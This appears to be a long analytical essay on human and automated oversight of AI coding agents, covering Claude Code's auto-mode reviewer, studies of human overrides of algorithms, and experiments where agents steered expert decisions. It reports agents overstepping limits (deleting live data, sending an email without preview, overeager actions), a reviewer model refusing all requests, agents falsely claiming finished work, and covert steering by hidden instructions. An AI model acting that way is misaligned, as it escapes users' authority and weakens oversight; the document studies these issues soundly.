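A second group of 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unwanted actions that the agent asked about. People who decided on every action approved only 40% of the same seven unwanted actions. Setting rules may have made people more willing to approve. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because a "never" rule blocked an action without a prompt, so the approval figures leave out the people most opposed to it. Even counting those automatic blocks, the group with rules stopped only 40% of the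 unwanted actions.

Participants felt about equally in control whether or not they had set rules. Choosing "ask" prevents harm only if the person is ready to refuse when the agent asks, even though the choice may feel cautious.

### How the automated reviewer decides

Auto mode also has a threshold, but its designers choose it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that some actions skip the reviewer, including reading files and editing them within the project. An AI model checks most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites, in two stages. In the first stage, the model decides quickly and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, it moves to a second stage, where it reasons about the same evidence before deciding.

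Anthropic tested the reviewer on ordinary actions from its own staff's work, overeager actions (those that went beyond what a user had authorised), and simulated attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the second stage, the reviewer requires more evidence before stopping an action, so it stops fewer good actions and misses more bad ones. For overeager actions, the criterion c rises from about −0.1 to 0.9. Sensitivity (d′) also rises, from about 2.9 to 3.6, presumably because the reviewer gets more information from the same evidence by reasoning. These estimates are rough because the 17% miss rate represents only about nine of 52 actions.

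In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user has an advantage over the reviewer because they know what they meant, but they can use it only if they read the prompt.

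As in Cursor, the agent receives the reason for a block and tries another way. The user must step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore often leads to one more attempt by the agent without interrupting anyone, so the reviewer can reasonably use a lower threshold for blocking than a person would.

Anthropic conceded in March that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Its August results suggest that few people are that careful, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

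An independent test found much weaker performance when users gave vague instructions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, often without stating which jobs or files it could touch. Its reviewer blocked 11 of 24 out-of-bounds actions (46%) and 19 of 52 allowed ones (37%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

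The researchers then added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change and resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell from 67% to 8%, and wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. (The starting figures differ from those in the first test because the reviewer doesn't always make the same decision twice.) Both kinds of error became rarer, so the reviewer had become better at telling good actions from bad ones, not just more or less willing to block.

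Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger model as the reviewer, and misses fell from ten to one. But this model refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The drop in misses came entirely from these automatic blocks. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Comparing harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model rated how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

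These figures come from real work, so they avoid the main weakness of the experiment with paid testers, but they describe only flagged sessions. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 24 of them. If the safety systems flagged 380 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions, or at least how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

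Users also chose their own mode. They may have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage, and used auto mode for safer tasks. If so, the comparison makes manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode may well have reduced harm, but these figures can't show by how much.

### When a detailed account makes a reviewer stricter

An overseer's threshold for intervening can also depend on how the agent describes its work, as in the September 2026 restaurant study by Chen and colleagues, which used AI models as overseers instead of people.

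When reviews did not name their restaurants, adding the most detailed procedural trace (an account of the steps taken) raised the average false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. The models' criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The extra false alarms reduced overall accuracy from 80% to 70%.

About 60% of the wrongful rejections included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurants eliminated this complaint, but three of the five models still rejected correct recommendations more often as the traces grew longer. Some treated any requirement the reviews did not confirm as unmet.

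Anthropic had a different risk in mind when it designed auto mode. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the reviewer sees, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something dangerous.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42% of practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skipped reviewing an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

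## Overrides as correction of an error

The obvious explanation for an override is that the agent made a mistake and the overseer corrected it. An override is corrective in this sense only if the agent's action was wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on whether anyone overrode it, and its replacement was better by that standard.

Without an independent standard, every override would count as a correction. For the shop's customer records, the standard might be that every address in the old database must appear in the new one. A script that drops second addresses fails this standard even if the developer approves it. Judgement calls have no such standard, so overriding one can't be a correction in this sense.

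The replacement for an overridden action might be the agent's next attempt, the developer's own work or nothing at all. Doing nothing is better than deleting a live database, but it may be worse than running a slightly clumsy script that would have finished the job.

### Hard cases

Suppose the developer rejects the conversion script because it looks slow. The script would have run quickly, but it would also have dropped the second addresses, a flaw the developer doesn't notice. If the developer then writes a script that keeps every address, the override is corrective, but only by luck, so it is poor evidence that the developer would catch the next faulty script. If the developer had only asked the agent for a faster version, the new script might have dropped the same addresses, and the override would not have corrected the error.

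A person can also replace a bad action with a worse one. The developer might spot the missing addresses, convert the records by hand and lose every customer's order history. In signal detection theory this is a hit, because the agent's action was bad, but the shop is worse off. Stopping an action partway can do damage too. If the developer interrupts the script halfway, the shop could be left with half its customers in each format, which may be harder to repair than a few hundred missing addresses.

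An override can be reasonable given the evidence at the time even if it corrects nothing, because the action would have done no harm. A developer who sees a command to delete a folder called "customers-live" has good reason to stop it, even if the folder holds an old copy that nobody needs. Such an override is a false alarm, as were most of the ideal overseer's overrides in the earlier example, where a miss did 20 times as much harm as a needless stop. An employer who rewarded only corrections would teach overseers to wait until they were nearly certain before stopping an action.

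Forecasts are harder to classify as right or wrong. An algorithm may advise a judge to release a defendant who has a 5% chance of missing court. If that defendant does miss court, the advice wasn't necessarily wrong, since 19 out of 20 similar defendants would have turned up. Researchers can only assess whether a person's overrides of such decisions improved the results over many cases.

### The same number of overrides, from 50 to 90 correct

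Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish how people rely on a system from how good the final decisions are. Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 70. The person in charge overrides 20 and accepts the other 80. Because each decision has only two possible answers, an override corrects the system's answer if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right.

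If all 20 overrides fall on the system's 30 wrong answers, the number of correct decisions rises from 70 to 90. If all 20 fall on right answers, it drops to 50. When *w* of the overrides fall on wrong answers, the result is:

correct decisions = 70 + *w* − (20 − *w*) = 50 + 2*w*

| Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 6 | 14 | 62 |
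| 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 15 | 5 | 80 |
| 20 | 0 | 90 |

Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones should expect about 62 correct decisions, because 30% of their overrides will fall on wrong answers by chance. They would do better to accept every answer. A person improves on the system only if more than half of their overrides are right.

You also can't tell how someone relied on the system from the number of correct decisions. A person could get 70 right by overriding nothing, or by overriding 60 answers of which 30 were wrong. With more than 60 overrides, the person does worse than the system alone, however well they choose which answers to override.

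Decisions can improve even when nobody gets better at spotting mistakes. If a person who overrides at random cuts their overrides from 20 to 10, the expected result rises from 62 to 66. Something like this may have happened in an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

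The arithmetic changes in two ways for agents. Rejecting a faulty script doesn't produce a working one, so if only half of the replacements for bad actions succeed, the best possible result falls from 90 to 80. But rejecting a good script may just lead to another good script, which makes needless overrides less harmful than they are in the table. The table also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which is often wrong for agents.

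### Measuring appropriate reliance

A person who accepts correct advice may have recognised that it was correct, or may have had the same answer in mind already. To separate these, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to decide on their own, then show them the AI's advice and let them decide again. They count only the cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ, and they calculate two shares:

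- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. Someone who never changes their mind gets the reverse, so neither measure means much without the other.

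Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Without highlights, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. With highlights, they were 38.9% and 69.5%.

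People without highlights seem to have mostly kept their first answer, whatever the advice. They gave up a right answer in 28% of cases where the AI was wrong (a self-reliance of 71.9%) and a wrong answer in only 30% of cases where it was right. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlights, the two rates were 31% and 39%, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

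Even this improvement is uncertain. The fall in self-reliance was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a fall of about ten points, roughly as large as the gain in AI reliance. Neither group passed Schemmer and colleagues' stricter test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why researchers need both measures. Explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed out features of the case. They also reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A single score could have hidden that people followed bad advice more often.

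Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. In their April 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found that ten used an older approach, based only on whether the advice and the final decision were right. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and the other two measured whether the AI's influence had been beneficial or harmful. These approaches can classify the same behaviour differently. If a person's initial answer and the AI's advice are both wrong but the person's final answer is right, the older approach counts this as appropriate reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. Percentages from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

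In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave an answer before they saw the advice. Developers rarely do this, because they hand a task to an agent to avoid doing it themselves. Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point about many real decisions, and add that people may cling to their first answer. A company could still collect something similar for a sample of tasks by having developers write down what a correct result must contain before they see the agent's plan.

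Twenty of the studies also used people without expertise in the task, and most had tasks with fixed right answers. The review notes that the output of generative AI often has no single right answer and that few researchers have worked out how to measure appropriate reliance on it.

### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

People were overriding algorithmic advice at work well before AI agents became common. Studies of these decisions show how experienced people use their power to disagree when the consequences are real. They can't show whether people would stop an action in progress, because advice has no effect until someone acts on it.

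*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

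The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool some incorrect data, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. Showing workers wrong scores on purpose, as an experiment, would have been unethical. The researchers recalculated the scores so they could compare the ones workers saw with the correct ones.

Workers overrode 34% of all the flags for mandatory investigation and 43% of those that the correct score would not have triggered. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. After the investigations, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers had often been right to worry.

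These workers could see the caller's account and the county's records, which still held the correct data. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people trained with the tool would do as well. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about automated plants.

The study shows that workers overrode mistaken scores more often than correct ones, but not that their overrides improved decisions overall. A correct score is only a better prediction than a mistaken one, so a report with a mistaken flag may still have deserved investigation for other reasons.

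### Judges and hiring managers

Overrides had much worse results in the courts of a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who decide which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention.

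A judge might override the algorithm because they rank defendants' risks differently, or because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, a judge who released 80% of defendants was compared with the algorithm releasing the 80% it rated safest. This is much like separating sensitivity from response bias, because it measures how well judges pick out risky defendants without penalising them for being strict or lenient.

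About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have identified them from their override rates. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

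Judges may also override for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge might expect less blame for a release that the algorithm had recommended.

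Evidence from hiring is also discouraging. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in a 2018 study, cited by Angelova and colleagues, that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires overall. Comparing managers requires accounting for differences in the jobs they were filling, since a manager with few good applicants might both override more and hire worse people.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

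*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the case, they might also see an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray.

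The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing radiologists these predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

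Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then sees that the AI suspects disease may become much more confident, even though both are reacting to the same shadow. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

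### When people know something the system doesn't

These studies measured different things, so their results can't be used to rank the professions by how well people override. But they suggest that overrides are likely to help when people have relevant information that the tool lacks or doesn't use. The child-welfare workers could see correct records that the faulty tool had missed. The best judges considered facts that the algorithm left out, and radiologists had clinical histories with information that an X-ray can't show.

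A person who knows more than the system may still fail to improve on it, because people can misuse extra information. Most of the judges also knew things that the algorithm did not, but they gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. A person without extra information can still improve on a system by making better use of what both can see, though this is harder when the system already weighs that shared information well.

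A developer often knows things that an agent doesn't, such as which customers matter most or that a database labelled "test" is live. An override based on such knowledge has a good chance of correcting an error. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections. An override is less likely to correct an error when the developer rejects a command because it looks unfamiliar, especially if the agent has read far more of the code.

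### What the blocked action would have done

To know whether an override corrected an error, someone has to know what would have happened without it, but nobody sees the effects of a blocked action. Overseers who block too much may therefore never find out, whereas a customer complaint may reveal a bad action they allowed.

The bail study had this problem. A defendant in jail can't miss court, so the researchers could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm therefore ranges from 0%, if every detained defendant would have misbehaved, to 98%, if every one would have behaved well.

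Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing judges, whom the court assigned to cases almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient ones released some people whom the strict ones would have detained. Suppose that among low-risk defendants, 12% misbehave when judges release 80% of them and 13% when judges release 90%. Extending this trend suggests that 14% would misbehave if judges released everyone. The researchers used such estimates to work out how the algorithm would have performed. The method assumes that the trend continues, which would be wrong if the last few defendants were much more dangerous than the rest. Other ways of extending the trend gave similar results.

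A company could randomly assign similar agent actions to strict and lenient overseers. It could also let through a random sample of the actions that overseers wanted to block, provided any harm would be small and reversible. With either method, the company could estimate how often a group's overrides corrected errors, but not whether a particular override did.

To check a single override, the company could replay the blocked action in a sandbox, using a copy of the system from that time. This suits a script that converts records, because the company can run it and count the missing addresses. It works less well for an email to a customer, because the copy can't show how the customer would have replied. Replaying one command may also be misleading if the agent would have noticed and fixed its mistake in the next step. The company could let the agent continue in the sandbox, but the agent might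 not make the same choices again.

Experts can review a decision later without anyone having to run the action. In the radiology experiment, five experienced chest radiologists assessed all 324 cases, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the average of their estimates was above 50%. Every case therefore had an answer to compare with, whatever the participants had decided. But the experts could share the same blind spots, and many chest conditions have no definitive test that would reveal this. The experts had also seen the clinical history, which may partly explain why participants who saw it agreed with them more.

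Experts who review an agent's actions should not know which ones the overseer blocked, because knowing could influence their judgment. They also need to assess what the overseer did instead. In the shop example, the company could run both the agent's rejected script and the developer's replacement on a copy of the old records. If the replacement keeps the addresses that the agent's script loses, and loses nothing else, the override was a correction.

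## Overrides as an expression of preference or authority

Suppose the agent's conversion script keeps every address and order, and the developer rejects it anyway. The developer might want a different layout, or might object that the agent chose the layout without asking. Comparing the old records with the new ones won't show the reason.

A person can override an agent that has made no mistake. In a preference override, the person replaces one acceptable result with another they like better. In an authority override, the person objects that the agent was not entitled to make the decision, even if it decided well.

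### A correct email, with and without permission

Suppose the shop has to tell its customers that their accounts will be offline for an hour. The agent drafts a clear, accurate email and shows it to the developer, who makes a preference override by rewriting it because it sounds stiff. Now suppose the agent sends the email without asking. The developer would have sent the same words, but makes an authority override by canceling the agent's access to the email account.

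Whether an override expresses a preference or authority depends on what the person would have accepted. Someone with only a preference would still object if the agent had asked first and then insisted on the same result, while someone defending their authority would object even to the result they wanted.

| | The agent asked first | The agent did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Result the person wanted | No objection | Authority override |
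| Acceptable result the person did not want | Preference override | Either or both |

An authority override can leave the result unchanged. A developer might reverse an agent's release of a shop's new website, check with the owner and release the same website an hour later. Someone comparing the two releases would find no difference and might conclude that the override was pointless.

The person who overrides an agent may also lack the authority to decide. For example, a developer might stop an email they like because the owner decides what customers are told, so the override doesn't show what the developer prefers.

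People may want to make a decision themselves because they will have to answer for it. The research institute Ai2 argues in *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* that scientists who delegate research tasks remain responsible for how the agent does the work.

People don't always let an AI agent act for them, even when it shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. The first advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons that fitted those values. The second matched their values only in its recommendation, and the third only in its reasons. Participants then chose which advisor, if any, to use for new tasks. They chose none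 in 12% of decisions about which one to consult, but in 38% of decisions about which one to let act on their behalf.

A clash of values doesn't easily explain these refusals, because the advisor that matched on both counts was always available. But the tasks were hypothetical, and some people may have doubted the advisors' competence. Someone could agree with an advisor about friendship but still expect it to write a clumsy message to a friend.

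### Students whose agent sent an email

*Assistant or Actor?*, the July 2026 study of students using OpenClaw, offers more direct evidence about authority. Its 20 participants were computer science undergraduates with little experience delegating to agents. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they used the agent to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check an assignment before submission. They worked with invented documents and a test email account.

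After each task, students rated the agent on seven five-point scales and described what had been most confusing or risky. Two researchers grouped these comments and the answers from a final survey by theme.

The agent sent the email to the professor without showing it to the students first. All 20 students raised this in their comments, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. On average, they rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, in which a person accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation.

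In a milder case from the planning task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them. An unwanted file is easy to delete, so they probably objected more to not being told than to any damage.

The email is a less clear example of pure authority than the researchers suggest. Students gave it an average of 3.70 for success, the lowest of the five tasks, so some may have disliked the email as well as the way the agent sent it. The instructions had also told them to have the agent draft and send a message, though permission to send an email may not cover sending one that nobody has read. One student admitted asking the agent to send it but still wanted a chance to act on a preference, saying the agent should have stopped for review because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

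The question about the most confusing or risky aspect also invited complaints. Still, all 20 students made the same complaint, which is striking given how few people in Wheeler and colleagues' survey had asked to keep the power to review or approve.

People do not always object when an agent exceeds its instructions. Most participants in Yan's simulation approved the unrequested call to the airport, but unlike the students, they had the chance to refuse it.

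### Departures from expected conduct

The taxonomy in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) covers a wider range of complaints about how agents behave. The paper defines a delegation failure as behaviour that departs from the user's expectations of how an agent should carry out a task. It excludes cases where the agent lacked the ability, such as when it could not solve a coding problem.

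The study collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. Its first categories came from 120 posts that described failures, 15 from each community. An AI model then searched larger samples for kinds of failure those categories had missed, which added six more. The final taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups.

Some of these failures, such as exceeding the requested scope or taking a major action without approval, would justify an authority override. Others involve errors that someone could check. For example, if an agent says it has finished a job when it hasn't, stopping it or making it try again is a correction, whatever the user expected. A complaint that an agent "didn't do what I wanted" therefore isn't enough by itself to show which kind of override it supports.

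An AI classifier found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure. When the researchers compared its labels with human labels on 95 posts, its positive labels were right 95% of the time on average, but it found only 66% of the failures, so the true number of posts is probably higher. Even an exact count wouldn't show how often agents misbehave, because people are more likely to report something unusual or frustrating.

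For this reason, Mittal and colleagues also gave 73 experienced users descriptions of specific failures. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than people who hadn't but considered it plausible. Some in the second group may have experienced the failure without realising. Users can't object to an agent exceeding its authority if they never find out, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an agent has stayed within its limits.

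### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who work with agents still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, using a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had.

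Each analyst used Claude Code to study a farm advisory service run by a fictional cooperative. They had to recommend whether to expand the service or close it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% but had not said how to measure productivity.

The analysts faced four choices about method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, called its lean, and hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for it. The German technology writer Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent was told not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's position had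 been fixed in advance.

They chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time.

| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight given to each farm | Equal, or according to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels adjusted for other differences | 82% |
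| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so the analysts would have agreed with it about half the time if it had no influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues measured its influence by how much more often people chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. With 86% agreement, that is 86% − 14%, or 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured, and half of those choices matched the agent's by chance.

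A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favoured. The agent's lean had a smaller effect of 17 points, and the result is inconclusive (p = 0.069). The lean may also have led people to make recommendations that their own estimates did not support, but the evidence for this was weaker still (23 points, p = 0.110).

The agent could still have affected the recommendation through the earlier choices. Each could move the estimate by several points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on four choices of method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An employer who let the analyst make the final recommendation might therefore have left much of the decision to the agent.

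The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These figures don't show that people concealed the agent's role or failed to notice it. On the questionnaire, they had to explain why they chose one option over the other, and people usually explain a choice by giving their reason, without saying where it came from. Someone who learned a method from a textbook might explain its advantages without mentioning the textbook.

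The researchers used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Analysts who know a field well may have firmer views about what to measure. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started, but the largest effects are too big for this to matter much.

An ordinary agent might also argue less persistently than one instructed to take a side, but it would still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned positions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

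### Why no answer counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong work. Both options were defensible for every choice, so analysts neither over-relied on the agent by following it nor under-relied on it by refusing. The measures of appropriate reliance and d′ don't apply because they need a right answer.

Other parts of an analysis can be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Accepting an invalid solution is over-reliance in the ordinary sense. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less of the test.

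The coin-flip experiment also included checks for serious flaws in method or code, which appeared in three of the 50 analyses done with the agent and six of the 11 done without it. But according to 新智元, the 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or approach. The comparison suggests that the agent prevented errors but can't show how many. An agent can reduce errors and still make most of the judgement calls.

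In *AI advice and expert judgment*, the statistician and blogger Turner (2026) worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. A reviewer who looked only for errors would miss this, because they could confirm that the code calculates yield per hectare correctly without asking why the analyst chose that measure.

### Persuasion, indifference or deference

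The analysts who followed the agent may have found its arguments convincing, or they may have been indifferent because either option seemed good enough. They may also have deferred to it because they thought it knew better or because they didn't want to argue. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

The analysts may have repeated the agent's arguments because they were persuaded by them. The confidence ratings are also consistent with persuasion. Analysts who always followed the agent gave their final recommendation an average confidence of 71 out of 100, compared with 73 for those who departed from it at least once. Those who always followed it might have been less confident if they had given in despite their doubts. But analysts who hadn't thought much about a choice could also have repeated the agent's arguments when asked for reasons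 in a questionnaire, because those arguments were the easiest to remember.

Indifference is plausible when the farms are fictional and both options are acceptable. It is a weaker explanation for the 38 cases in which analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its view. They changed their minds in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. If the agent disagreed in about half of the 38 cases, the 60% represents only about a dozen changes of mind. Some of the stated preferences may also have been weak.

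*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that a study of 50 people found no reliable link between how much AI influenced them and their research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

To test how much an agent's arguments matter, researchers could have some agents state a preference without arguing for it. If people followed these agents nearly as often as agents that gave arguments, the arguments could not explain much of the effect. Researchers could also separate indifference from deference by making the agent's option take an extra half-hour of work. Indifferent people would tend to avoid the extra work, which deferential people would be more likely to accept.

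### The argument from silence to endorsement

A company might treat the absence of an override as a sign that the overseer endorsed the agent's choice. The argument has three premises:

1. The person noticed that there was a choice.
2. The person had a view about it.
3. The person could have acted on that view cheaply.

If all three are true and the person did nothing, the company infers that they agreed with the agent. This inference also assumes that people who disagree will usually say so when it is easy to do so.

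The coin-flip experiment gives mixed support to the first premise. Analysts later remembered most of what they had chosen, so they had noticed the decisions. But an analyst could remember using yield per hectare without having realised at the time that another measure would have been reasonable. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Cornelißen reports that participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions. Some may have known the alternatives already, so this figure doesn't show how many overlooked them.

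The second premise is weaker. In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers think many analysts had no opinion at that point. Analysts stated a preference in only 38 of the 200 choices about method (19%). Other analysts may have had views they didn't state, or formed them after hearing the agent's argument. A view formed that way can still support endorsement, but it doesn't show what the analyst would have chosen without the agent.

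The third premise looks stronger, because an analyst could send one message asking the agent to use the other method, and the agent would then do most of the extra work. But the analyst might feel obliged to answer a fluent argument about an unfamiliar subject, which could seem like too much trouble for a choice with no wrong answer.

One analyst came close to meeting all three conditions. According to 新智元, the analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before giving it to Claude Code. The agent wrote the code but argued for changing two of the main choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

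That reply could mean that the analyst found the argument convincing or didn't think the point was worth disputing. But at least there was an earlier plan to compare with the final choice. For most decisions, the record contained no such evidence of disagreement, even if the agent's influence was just as strong.

The third premise is false in the case of the students' email. The students couldn't recall the message once the agent had sent it, so the record would contain no override. Yet all 20 objected to how the agent had acted, so a company would have been wrong to take the lack of an override as permission from any of them.

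Even when there is good reason to infer that a person endorsed an agent's action, the endorsement may cover only the result. A developer who leaves a good email uncorrected may be happy with its wording and still want the agent to ask next time. The company would need to ask separately whether the developer also accepted the agent's authority to act on its own.

### When following the agent is good judgement

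There is a good case that the analysts did nothing wrong. People should change their minds when they hear a good argument, and an analyst who rejected every suggestion to prove their independence would be a poor colleague. The agent argued honestly for options that competent people could defend, and the analysts' choices can still be their own even if the agent supplied the reasons.

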